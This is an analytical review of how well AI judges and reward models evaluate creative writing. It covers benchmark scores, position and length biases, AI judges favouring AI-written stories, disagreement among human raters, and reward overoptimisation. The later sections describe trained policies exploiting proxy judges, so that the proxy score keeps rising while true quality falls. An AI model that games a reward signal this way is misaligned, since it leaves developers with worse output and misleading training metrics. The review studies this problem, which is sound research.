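*Beyond Correctness* reports a score of 81.8% for generative reward models and concludes that judging taste may require written reasoning. The 81.8% is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and 50.3% and 62.6% in Chinese. The paper's discussion section gives 62.5% as the score of the best bilingual reward model, which contradicts its results table.

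The scalar models' results have a problem too. In English, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a 27-billion-parameter general model have identical scores in seven of eight genres and identical averages, and they differ by exactly one point in the remaining genre. Models this different are unlikely to agree so closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Removing both rows raises the scalar average from 52.7% to 54.7%. The three generative models average 64.6% over both languages, a lead of about 10 points rather than the 30 the paper emphasises.

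Even that smaller advantage may not come from the reasoning. The related models RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B are the same size and both reason before choosing, yet their English scores differ by 25 points, so something else about their training must matter a great deal. Among the general-purpose judges, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model run at high effort, scored 48.1% in English, and the paper finds no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

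In LitBench, by contrast, training judges to explain their verdicts made them less accurate. Fein and colleagues found that generative reward models trained to answer with a single letter did about as well as scalar ones. When the models were trained to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations before answering, their agreement with readers fell to 72%. The content of the explanations had little to do with whether the verdict was right, except that judges that discussed plot were right noticeably more often. Agreement may have fallen because the models were learning to reason like a weaker judge, since GPT-4.1 itself agreed with readers only 70% of the time. *Rewarding Creativity*, where a generative judge did beat a scalar model, avoided some of this problem by filtering the explanations.

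Giving the judge something to compare against may help more than asking it to reason. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), the judge analyses each story and then rates it relative to a reference story. Its pairwise agreement with people reached 75%, which the paper reports as a 15% improvement. However, the method needs a suitable reference for every prompt, and if all the candidates are much worse than the reference, they all get the lowest mark. This could easily happen early in a model's training.

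### Newer judges, and the effect of which story comes first

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models with published results. It tested eight judges on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 scored 59.1% and 55.9%. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored highest at 63.9%. Differences of a few points could be luck in a sample this small, but there is no sign that newer or larger models judge creative writing better. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but did not improve the other seven.

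There is no known comparable test of the frontier models from late 2026. Researchers already use models newer than GPT-5.2 as judges. For example, *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories and uses GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the results. But using these models as judges doesn't show how often they agree with readers. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) compares AI ratings with those of more than ten people and calls the AI ratings robust, but it supports this with worked examples, which cannot show how often the AI and human ratings disagree.

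Showing each pair twice also exposed a basic fault in the judges, which sometimes contradicted themselves. If a judge picks lighthouse story A when A is shown first, then picks B when B is shown first, it has chosen the first position both times, and its answers don't show which story it rates higher. Chen and colleagues report how often such contradictions happened. A contradictory pair always contributes one right and one wrong answer, so it counts as 50% in the average. If a judge contradicts itself on a share $i$ of pairs and its overall agreement is $g$, its agreement on the remaining pairs is therefore $(g - i/2)/(1-i)$. The last column of the table applies this formula.

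| Judge | Agreement, both orders averaged | Pairs on which the judge contradicted itself | Agreement on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
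| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs, so the two worst results show a real bias towards one position. Consistent verdicts don't necessarily match human judgement. Kimi K2.6 is almost always consistent, but it agrees with the annotators only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is seldom consistent, but its consistent verdicts match the annotators' about 72% of the time, an estimate based on only about 100 pairs. A developer who wanted labels from this judge could still keep the consistent verdicts and discard the rest, as *Rewarding Creativity* did with Gemini's.

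Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, but it has become common in research. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training small judges, does it for every LitBench pair. The remaining biases are harder to deal with because they concern the text itself, so changing the order doesn't remove them. They also matter more for training than their effect on agreement suggests. A policy that learns from thousands of verdicts still moves in roughly the right direction if the judge's mistakes are random, but if the mistakes all favour the same feature, the policy learns to produce that feature.

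### A preference for AI-written stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI judges favour AI writing. It compares 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and one large open-source AI judge scored each story from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written it.

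The human readers rated the AI stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, and found no reliable difference in the other qualities. The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
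| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The size of the judge's bias depends on which quality is being rated. For novelty, the judge favours AI stories by 0.70 points and readers favour them by 0.15. For creativity as a whole, the gaps are almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.11. Only the judge's creativity gap is statistically significant, because the judge gave nearly every story the same mark, which left much less random variation to hide a small difference. Its marks are so close to the maximum that the scale could not have shown a larger gap. The two groups of stories also answered different prompts, which adds some noise to both comparisons.

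The compressed marks would be a problem for training even without any bias. GRPO needs drafts to receive different rewards, and the judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities. Its marks varied more for the human stories, but its ranking of them for creativity matched the readers' only weakly, with a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.23. This means it put about 62 of every 100 pairs in the same order as the readers, ignoring ties. The correlation for surprise was 0.01.

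StoryRMB seems to show a much larger bias, given the drop from 94% to 54% when one of the stories is human. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models in general did considerably worse on these sets. But the result depends on the human story being correctly labelled as the best. Of the 600 sets that originally contained a human story, annotators confirmed it as the best in 509 and were unsure about the other 91, so they never preferred a machine's story. Tutone and colleagues' readers, who scored human stories from the same forum blind, found them no better than AI stories on any quality. The AI writers in that study were newer, and the filtering for StoryRMB removed very short human stories, so the two results could both be correct. But some of StoryRMB's human stories may not have been the best of the four, in which case judges were marked wrong for choosing a better one.

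### Do judges favour their own writing?

A model's preference for its own text is a narrower bias than a preference for AI text in general. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models tended to rate their own news summaries above those written by other models and by people, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. Tutone and colleagues also call their result "self-preference", but they pooled stories from five writers, so their comparison shows a preference for AI stories in general. GPT-4o's high score on StoryRMB is equally hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote some of the candidates.

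To isolate a judge's bias toward its own fiction, researchers would have to compare its choices with readers' choices on the same pairs of stories. If the judge picks its own stories over another model's 70% of the time and readers pick the judge's stories 60% of the time, the judge favors them by 10 percentage points more than readers do. Without the readers' figure, the 70% might only mean that the judge writes better stories.

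One proposed mechanism is predictability. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each next word of a text, on average, and a model's own writing has low perplexity for that model. Tutone and colleagues found that their judge gave less predictable text lower marks on all eleven qualities, including novelty and surprise. Readers showed the same tendency on most qualities, but only weakly.

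Post-training could plausibly cause this, since it tends to make a model's writing more predictable and might shift its taste in the same direction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested the idea on small models at successive stages of training. Each judge first had to distinguish an intact story from the same words in random order. It then compared 200 pairs of stories from a different family of models, so that it never judged its own family's writing. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their taste as judges. The story pairs came from only ten prompts, and larger models may behave differently. If the finding holds, developers cannot assume that a judge with less post-training would have less conventional taste.

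### Fluency and length

AI judges recognise fluent prose more easily than good characterisation, and they seem to rely on it. Xia and colleagues sorted the StoryRMB sets by the quality that most separated the winner from the losers. GPT-4o found the winner in 73.3% of the sets where that quality was fluency, compared with 63.7% for creativity and 63.4% for coherence. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found it in 60.4% of the fluency sets and 47.0% of the characterisation sets. The sorting used scores from other AI judges, so a "fluency" set is one where those judges found a difference in fluency. The pattern shows only that judges do better when the better story is also the more fluent one. A test for bias would need pairs in which the less fluent story is better.

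Tutone and colleagues examined which qualities go with a high mark for creativity. Readers' marks were most closely associated with novelty, originality, surprise and value. The AI judge's marks correlated most strongly with elaboration, or how detailed a story is, and did not correlate with surprise. Training a model on the AI judge's marks would therefore reward added description more than an unexpected ending.

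Reward models can learn a preference for length from their training data. Before the LitBench pairs were balanced for length, a reward model could get nearly two thirds of them right by choosing the longer story. A model that Fein and colleagues trained on unbalanced pairs chose the longer story in most cases. It reached 70% on the balanced test, against 78% for the best model trained on balanced pairs. This gap overstates the effect of the bias, because the biased model was also smaller. Readers' preference for longer stories is not an error, and may reflect the effort that went into them. It becomes harmful in a reward model when a policy learns that it can earn the same reward by padding.

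Length also complicates the scores on WritingPreferenceBench. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although *Beyond Correctness* describes the benchmark as matched for length. A few very long winners account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792. A judge that simply preferred longer texts would probably have scored above 50%, so length bias is unlikely to explain why so many judges did no better than chance.

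## How reliable is human feedback, and whose taste does it record?

Every agreement rate for an AI judge is calculated by treating human labels as the right answers, but readers often disagree. Suppose two people compare the same two lighthouse stories and pick different ones. One of them may have been careless or undecided, and might pick the other story tomorrow. Or their tastes may differ, and they would make the same choices every time. More ratings will average out carelessness and indecision, but a difference in taste will remain because it is a real difference between readers.

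### Inconsistent readers and divided readers

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of comparisons on which two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. A version called Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters.

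Suppose raters agree on 58% of story pairs and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then 0.16, and two very different audiences could produce it:

- Every reader has the same taste but slips on 30% of pairs. Two readers agree when both are right or both slip, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.
- Nobody slips, but on each pair 70% of readers firmly prefer one story and 30% firmly prefer the other. Two readers drawn at random again agree 58% of the time.

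Researchers would have to show the same readers the same pairs again to tell these audiences apart. The careless readers would repeat only 58% of their answers, while the divided readers would repeat all of theirs.

A majority vote works well when readers are careless. If each reader is right 70% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time. If readers instead differ in taste, and 70% of them prefer one text, the same vote picks that text just as often, and the label doesn't record the smaller group's preference.

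An evenly divided audience is worse still for a standard reward model. Suppose half the readers always prefer spare prose and half always prefer ornate prose. Shown one story of each sort, 100 readers give each story 50 picks. If the reward model scores the spare story higher by $d$, its average loss is

$$L(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest at $d = 0$, at about 0.69, and a gap of 1 in either direction raises it to 0.81. The reward model therefore gives the two stories equal scores, as it would if all 100 readers had tossed coins. These scores give the policy no guidance on the quality these readers care about most.

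Averaging can also favour a story that is nobody's first choice. For example, a third version might be in a middling style, with each reader privately scoring their favourite style at 2, the middling one at 1 and the style they dislike at −2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, readers who prefer spare prose pick the spare story over the middling one 73% of the time, but those who prefer ornate prose pick it only 5% of the time. The spare and ornate stories each win 39% of their comparisons with the middling one. A reward model trained on everyone's picks scores the middling story 0.45 higher than either. With $\beta$ at 0.1, and a starting model equally likely to write each of the three, the trained policy would write the middling story about 90 times as often as the spare one. A reward model trained on either group alone would have ranked that group's favourite first.

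### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the preferences of trained writers with those of general readers. They recruited 28 writers, 27 of whom had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American university. For each excerpt of 200 to 450 words, a writer imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Alice Munro. The writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the excerpt's content. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts.

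GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, did the same task from the same instructions as the writers. The team also gave the task to 30 copies of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the books of a different living author. To train each copy, the team cut the author's books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the passage. The team left out the original passage that the test was based on.

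Judges then compared a human excerpt with a machine one without knowing that AI was involved. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 lay judges recruited online judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. They chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task that showed them the original passage, the one closer to the author's style. The majority decided each pair.

When the models were only prompted, experts preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of pairs. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI text in 62.2%. Lay judges leaned towards the AI text for quality in both conditions, though their 56% preference for the prompted models' text could be due to chance, given 150 pairs. On style, they slightly preferred the human imitations of an author to the prompted models' imitations.

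A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), reports judgements from 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers, a much larger lay sample than the original 131. The expert results are not a replication and should count only once, because both papers describe the same number of writers, the same 50 authors and the same 240 pairs, with the same ethics approval number and matching figures for expert agreement. The general readers add new evidence, since 19 or 21 of them judged each pair, although they may include the original 131.

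The companion paper reports odds ratios, which need some care. For experts judging the quality of prompted text, the ratio is 0.13, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of this size as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. In a choice between two, that is the square of the ordinary odds:

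$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the AI text. A ratio of 0.13 means that experts chose the human text in about 73% of individual judgements, or slightly less than three times as often as the AI text. Taking the majority of three experts turns this into the larger figure of 82.7% of pairs. The table converts the general readers' ratios in the same way.

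| Models and question | Experts, majority of three: AI text preferred | Lay judges, majority of five: AI text preferred | 516 general readers, single judgements: AI text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 17.3% | 56.0% | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 28.0% | 47.3% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 62.2% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 81.1% | 80.0% | 80% |

The larger sample clearly shows that general readers preferred even the prompted models' writing for quality and had no real preference on style. The fine-tuning result for experts is less certain. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which the team paired with three human ones, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 machine texts. The team also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them.

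We can learn little from these results about training on human feedback, because the team fine-tuned the author-specific models on books and used the judges' choices only to evaluate the finished excerpts. The experiment did not test whether training on the experts' choices would have improved the models more or less than training on the books. The team also gave writers and models the content of each excerpt in advance, so the judges were comparing prose rather than plots.

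### The reasons readers gave

Expert and lay judges also had to explain each choice. Experts wrote 126 words on average and lay judges 79. Experts tended to discuss point of view, a character's inner life and particular images or sentences, and they often objected to the same fault. For example, two experts comparing two imitations of Annie Ernaux separately criticised the same excerpt for explaining too much. Lay judges more often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they usually called a passage moving or powerful without saying why. One lay judge complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences, had unbearably long ones.

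Some of the disagreement was clearly about taste. In one pair, an excerpt described a character named Kant in a dense, slangy voice. An expert preferred it because the slang revealed his personality and the online world he lived in. A lay judge had to reread it, found its conversational style hard to follow, and chose the plainer excerpt. Both noticed the same feature but valued it differently, so asking them again would probably not have made them agree.

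The wording of the question may have encouraged lay judges to reward smooth prose. It listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria for all judges, and described fluency as natural and smooth writing. A question about originality or voice might have produced a different majority from the same readers. In an interview after the experiment, one expert writer who had chosen AI text also realised that they had been looking "primarily for just readability".

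Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for measurable features that might explain why experts disliked prompted text. An AI detector flagged 97% of these excerpts, and the more machine-like it rated an excerpt, the less often experts chose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. General readers did not penalise text that the detector flagged. After the models were fine-tuned, the detector flagged only 3% of their excerpts, and clichés no longer measurably explained the experts' choices.

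General readers agreed little about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 for prompted models and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, but carelessness could produce the same numbers. They excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but the two excerpts together are 400 to 900 words long and take roughly two to four minutes to read. Someone who skimmed a quarter of the text could have passed this check. The team also required written reasons and excluded people who used AI to write them, which should have removed some of the least serious raters.

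It is also hard to tell from the readers' other answers whether they were careless or had different tastes. Each reader made about 18 judgements on average, too few to sort them confidently into groups by taste. As a whole, the group consistently leaned towards the AI text, which random clicking would not have produced. A reward model trained on many such readers could at least learn that leaning.

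### How closely experts agree

Psychologists have long relied on agreement between experts to measure creativity. In 1982, Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people respond to the same prompt and experts in the field rate the results independently, without agreed criteria. This work produced the close agreement on poetry and prose that Fein and colleagues cite. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries call the technique a "gold standard" in creativity research but warn that choices of procedure affect its reliability.

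Amabile's finding is compatible with the disagreement between individual experts in the newer studies. Research with her technique often reports the reliability of a whole panel's average, whereas kappa compares individual judges. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Reliability means how closely the panel's average would correlate with that of another, similar panel. When two judges' ratings correlate at $r = 0.3$, they often disagree, but a panel of ten such judges has a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a panel of three. A developer who pays one expert to label each pair will therefore get much noisier labels than Amabile's results might suggest.

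Agreement between judges also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Researchers have often used the technique on writing by students and schoolchildren, some of whom write much better than others. Judges will agree less when every candidate text is competent, as is often the case late in a policy's training.

High agreement among experts also doesn't show that all readers value the same qualities. The 28 writers were aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and came from a small group of programmes. They also wrote the human excerpts, so when they preferred human text, they were choosing work by people with very similar training. One of them told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that MFA students arrive having read the same books and learn to write in a very specific way. Another compared the sameness of AI prose to that of MFA prose. A reward model trained on these writers' choices would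 learn a fairly consistent taste, but it might poorly serve readers of romance or science fiction.

### Whose jokes win the New Yorker caption contest?

Each week, *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Its editors choose three finalists, and visitors to a website separately rate the entries as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compiles more than 250 million of these ratings, on over 2.2 million captions from eight years of contests. Each cartoon's captions are therefore judged by both a few editors and a large crowd.

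The crowd's and editors' choices often differ. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022), three people tried to tell a highly rated cartoon caption from an ordinary one. They identified the crowd's favourite 83.7% of the time but the editors' finalist only 64.6%. The crowd's task may have been easier, since its favourites come from the very top of thousands of entries. Even so, a language model fine-tuned on other contests matched the three people on the editors' choices, at 64.5%, without any information about the cartoon. The editors must therefore have some preference in wording that a model can learn but ordinary readers don't reliably share.

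In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five experts on the New Yorker caption contest, including its founder Bob Mankoff, to pick the funnier caption in pairs from 50 contests each. On average, the experts agreed with the crowd 78% of the time when it had ranked the two captions 1st and 1,000th, and 61.6% of the time when it had ranked them 30th and 300th. A contest gets more than 6,000 entries, so a caption ranked 300th is still in about the top 5%.

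Any two experts agreed on 77% of the wide-gap pairs and 68% of the narrow ones. Zhou and colleagues report kappas of 0.36 and 0.23, which look low beside those percentages. If chance agreement were 50%, the 77% would give a kappa of 0.54. The reported 0.36 implies chance agreement of about 64%. That would make sense if the team recorded each answer as a pick for or against the crowd's favourite, because most answers would then fall into one category, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers coded their answers in the same way.

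The narrow-gap results also reflect some uncertainty in the crowd's ranking. An algorithm directs most ratings to the captions most likely to win, so leading captions receive 1,000 to 5,000 ratings and unlikely ones fewer than 100, according to Zhang and colleagues. An average based on 100 ratings has about six times the random error of one based on 4,000, so when an expert disagrees with the crowd's ranking of two lower captions, that ranking may be due to chance.

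AI judges could learn this crowd's taste from its ratings, but not from a description of its members. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine prompts that asked a model to imagine being someone from the contest's world, such as Mankoff or a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up with the magazine. The best prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement with the crowd from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs, which could be luck. On the full test, GPT-4o was given the best of these prompts, worked examples and written explanations of the jokes, and it reached 67.3% on pairs with wide gaps and 53.9% on pairs with narrow ones. Fine-tuning it on 5,580 pairs from other contests raised these figures to 82.4% and 63.2%.

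The paper presents these results as expert-level performance, but the experts and the model had different tasks. The experts chose the caption they found funnier, while the model was trained to predict the crowd's choice. The experts' 78% therefore measures how often they agreed with the website's visitors, and an expert with excellent but unusual taste would score badly. The fine-tuned model has learned one audience's sense of humour, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and its judgments might transfer poorly to jokes for other audiences.

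### What votes leave out

The caption contest averages its ratings, so showing a caption to more people doesn't by itself raise its score. Reddit displays a running total of votes, which depends heavily on how many people saw a story. Suppose 1,000 people read an early story and 5% vote for it, while 200 people read a later one and 15% vote for it. The early story wins by 50 votes to 30, although readers of the later story were three times as likely to vote for it.

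LitBench reduces this problem by pairing stories only when the one posted later had more votes. Fein and colleagues also tested two larger, less filtered training sets. Reward models levelled off at 65% agreement with readers when trained on the set that ignored posting time, and at 70% on the set that accounted for posting time but did not balance length. The first set was about nine times the size of the final one, but the extra pairs did not make up for the missing filters.

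Filtering cannot remove the influence of the forum's own habits. Fein and colleagues note that upvotes may reflect community norms as well as quality. To see which qualities attracted votes, they trained a simple model on interpretable features such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts of tone. It correctly predicted 61.2% of held-out choices, so recognisable literary qualities account for some of the votes. But a community can strongly like introspection or sudden changes of tone, so the result doesn't separate good writing from what this forum enjoys.

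Vote totals also don't show how an audience is divided. A story with 300 votes may have pleased most of its readers slightly or a minority intensely, and the total doesn't identify who voted. The contest's averages can also obscure disagreement. If the three ratings count as 1, 2 and 3, a caption that everyone finds somewhat funny averages 2, as does one that half the raters find funny and half find unfunny. Researchers could see the difference in the individual ratings, but a reward model trained only on the averages would score both captions the same.

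## When does AI feedback stop improving creative output?

Every judge described so far disagrees with readers on some pairs of stories. Early in training this may do little harm, because a weak policy has many ways to improve and a fairly accurate judge will reward most of them. Once the policy has made the obvious improvements, a larger share of its score gains may come from the judge's mistakes. AI feedback has stopped helping when the score from the training judge, the proxy, keeps rising while the score from a separate reference evaluator levels off or falls, and training past that point is called overoptimisation.

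A developer who watches only the proxy will miss the point where the output stops improving. Lambert describes a common pattern in which the reward keeps climbing and the training run looks healthy, while results on separate evaluations peak and then decline. The same thing can happen without training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes loops in which one model writes and another repeatedly judges the result. The judge's score can keep rising while the text gets worse.

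### A formula for the peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where the peak occurs. Human labels for every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labelers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

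For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the true gain over the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the policy's divergence from that model. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the policy improves at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The gain is largest at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, chosen only for illustration.

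| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 9 | 81 | 1.09 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The gain stays within about 6% of its maximum between distances of 3 and 6, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact best step. Training to a distance of 12.2 would leave the policy no better than when it started, although the proxy score might rise steadily throughout.

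A small change in $b$ moves the peak a long way. With $b$ at 0.3, the peak comes at a distance of 10.3, with a gain of 3.1. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower $b$ and almost the same $a$, so policies could move further from the starting model before their true score fell. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one started from a higher score and gained less. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't raise the peak and had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

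The true score falls only if the judge's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the texts the judge learned from. For example, a judge may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random errors slow the rise in the true score but can't reverse it. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score.

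The same curve fits DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the reference and found that the curve had half the prediction error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length during training did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

More preference data should delay the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

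$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the developer stops too early and wastes some of the data. If it is much larger, the extra divergence mostly gives the policy room to exploit the proxy. Doubling the number of comparisons raises $\log M$ by only 0.7, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises its square root by about 12%.

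To test the formula, the team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than by people. The square-root curve fitted the peak scores closely, but a curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The team chose or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than this kind of selection for the same improvement. The formula therefore can't give a developer a divergence limit for training a story-writing model.

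### A more accurate judge can train a worse writer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied overoptimisation in fiction. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which they call Gold, on 21,000 LitBench pairs, whose labels come from Reddit votes. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled nearly 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and the team trained proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Each size came in two versions:

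- The answer-only judge names the better story straight away. It learned by imitating Gold's verdicts.
- The reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it answers. It learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched Gold's.

The team used these judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team saved stories from the policy and rated that snapshot on the Elo scale, which chess players use. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units:

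$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead means the evaluator would prefer the higher-rated snapshot's story about 64% of the time. Each rating is relative to the other snapshots in its comparison group, called an arena, so ratings from different arenas can't be compared.

The reasoning judges matched Gold's labels more often at every size. But in one arena, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

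| Policy size (parameters) | Judge size (parameters) | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
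| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, so Gold would pick the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. The paper reports one run for each combination, and the intervals cover only the uncertainty in comparing the finished stories, so a second run could reverse some of the smaller gaps.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing between versions of the same judge. In a separate experiment, the team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during training. The 300-step version matched more of Gold's labels than the 250-step version (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the 250-step version trained the better policy. All these accuracy figures were measured on pairs of human-written stories, not on stories the policy wrote.

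Across the eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, losing an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges. In one run in another arena, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from Gold fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, Gold would have preferred the step-320 version about 85% of the time.

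Part of the average losses may be noise. In the same arena, another policy's rating from Gold rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps. With ratings this noisy, the highest of 47 will usually be inflated by chance, so a policy that had stopped changing would still appear to decline from its peak. For the same reason, a single bad snapshot is weak evidence that a policy is past its peak.

Using a larger judge generally raised the policy's peak score, even when the smaller judge was already larger than the policy. In the eight-setting arena, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with an answer-only judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion judge. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, as the policy peaked at 1,507 with the 8-billion judge and 1,451 with the 14-billion judge. The best answer-only runs peaked between steps 420 and 460 of a window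 of about 460 steps, so it's unclear when they would have stopped improving. The largest policy, by contrast, peaked around step 130 with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

Holding a policy too close to its starting point also limited its improvement. In another arena, weakening the drift penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to more than 1,100, and the weakest penalty tested gave the best result.

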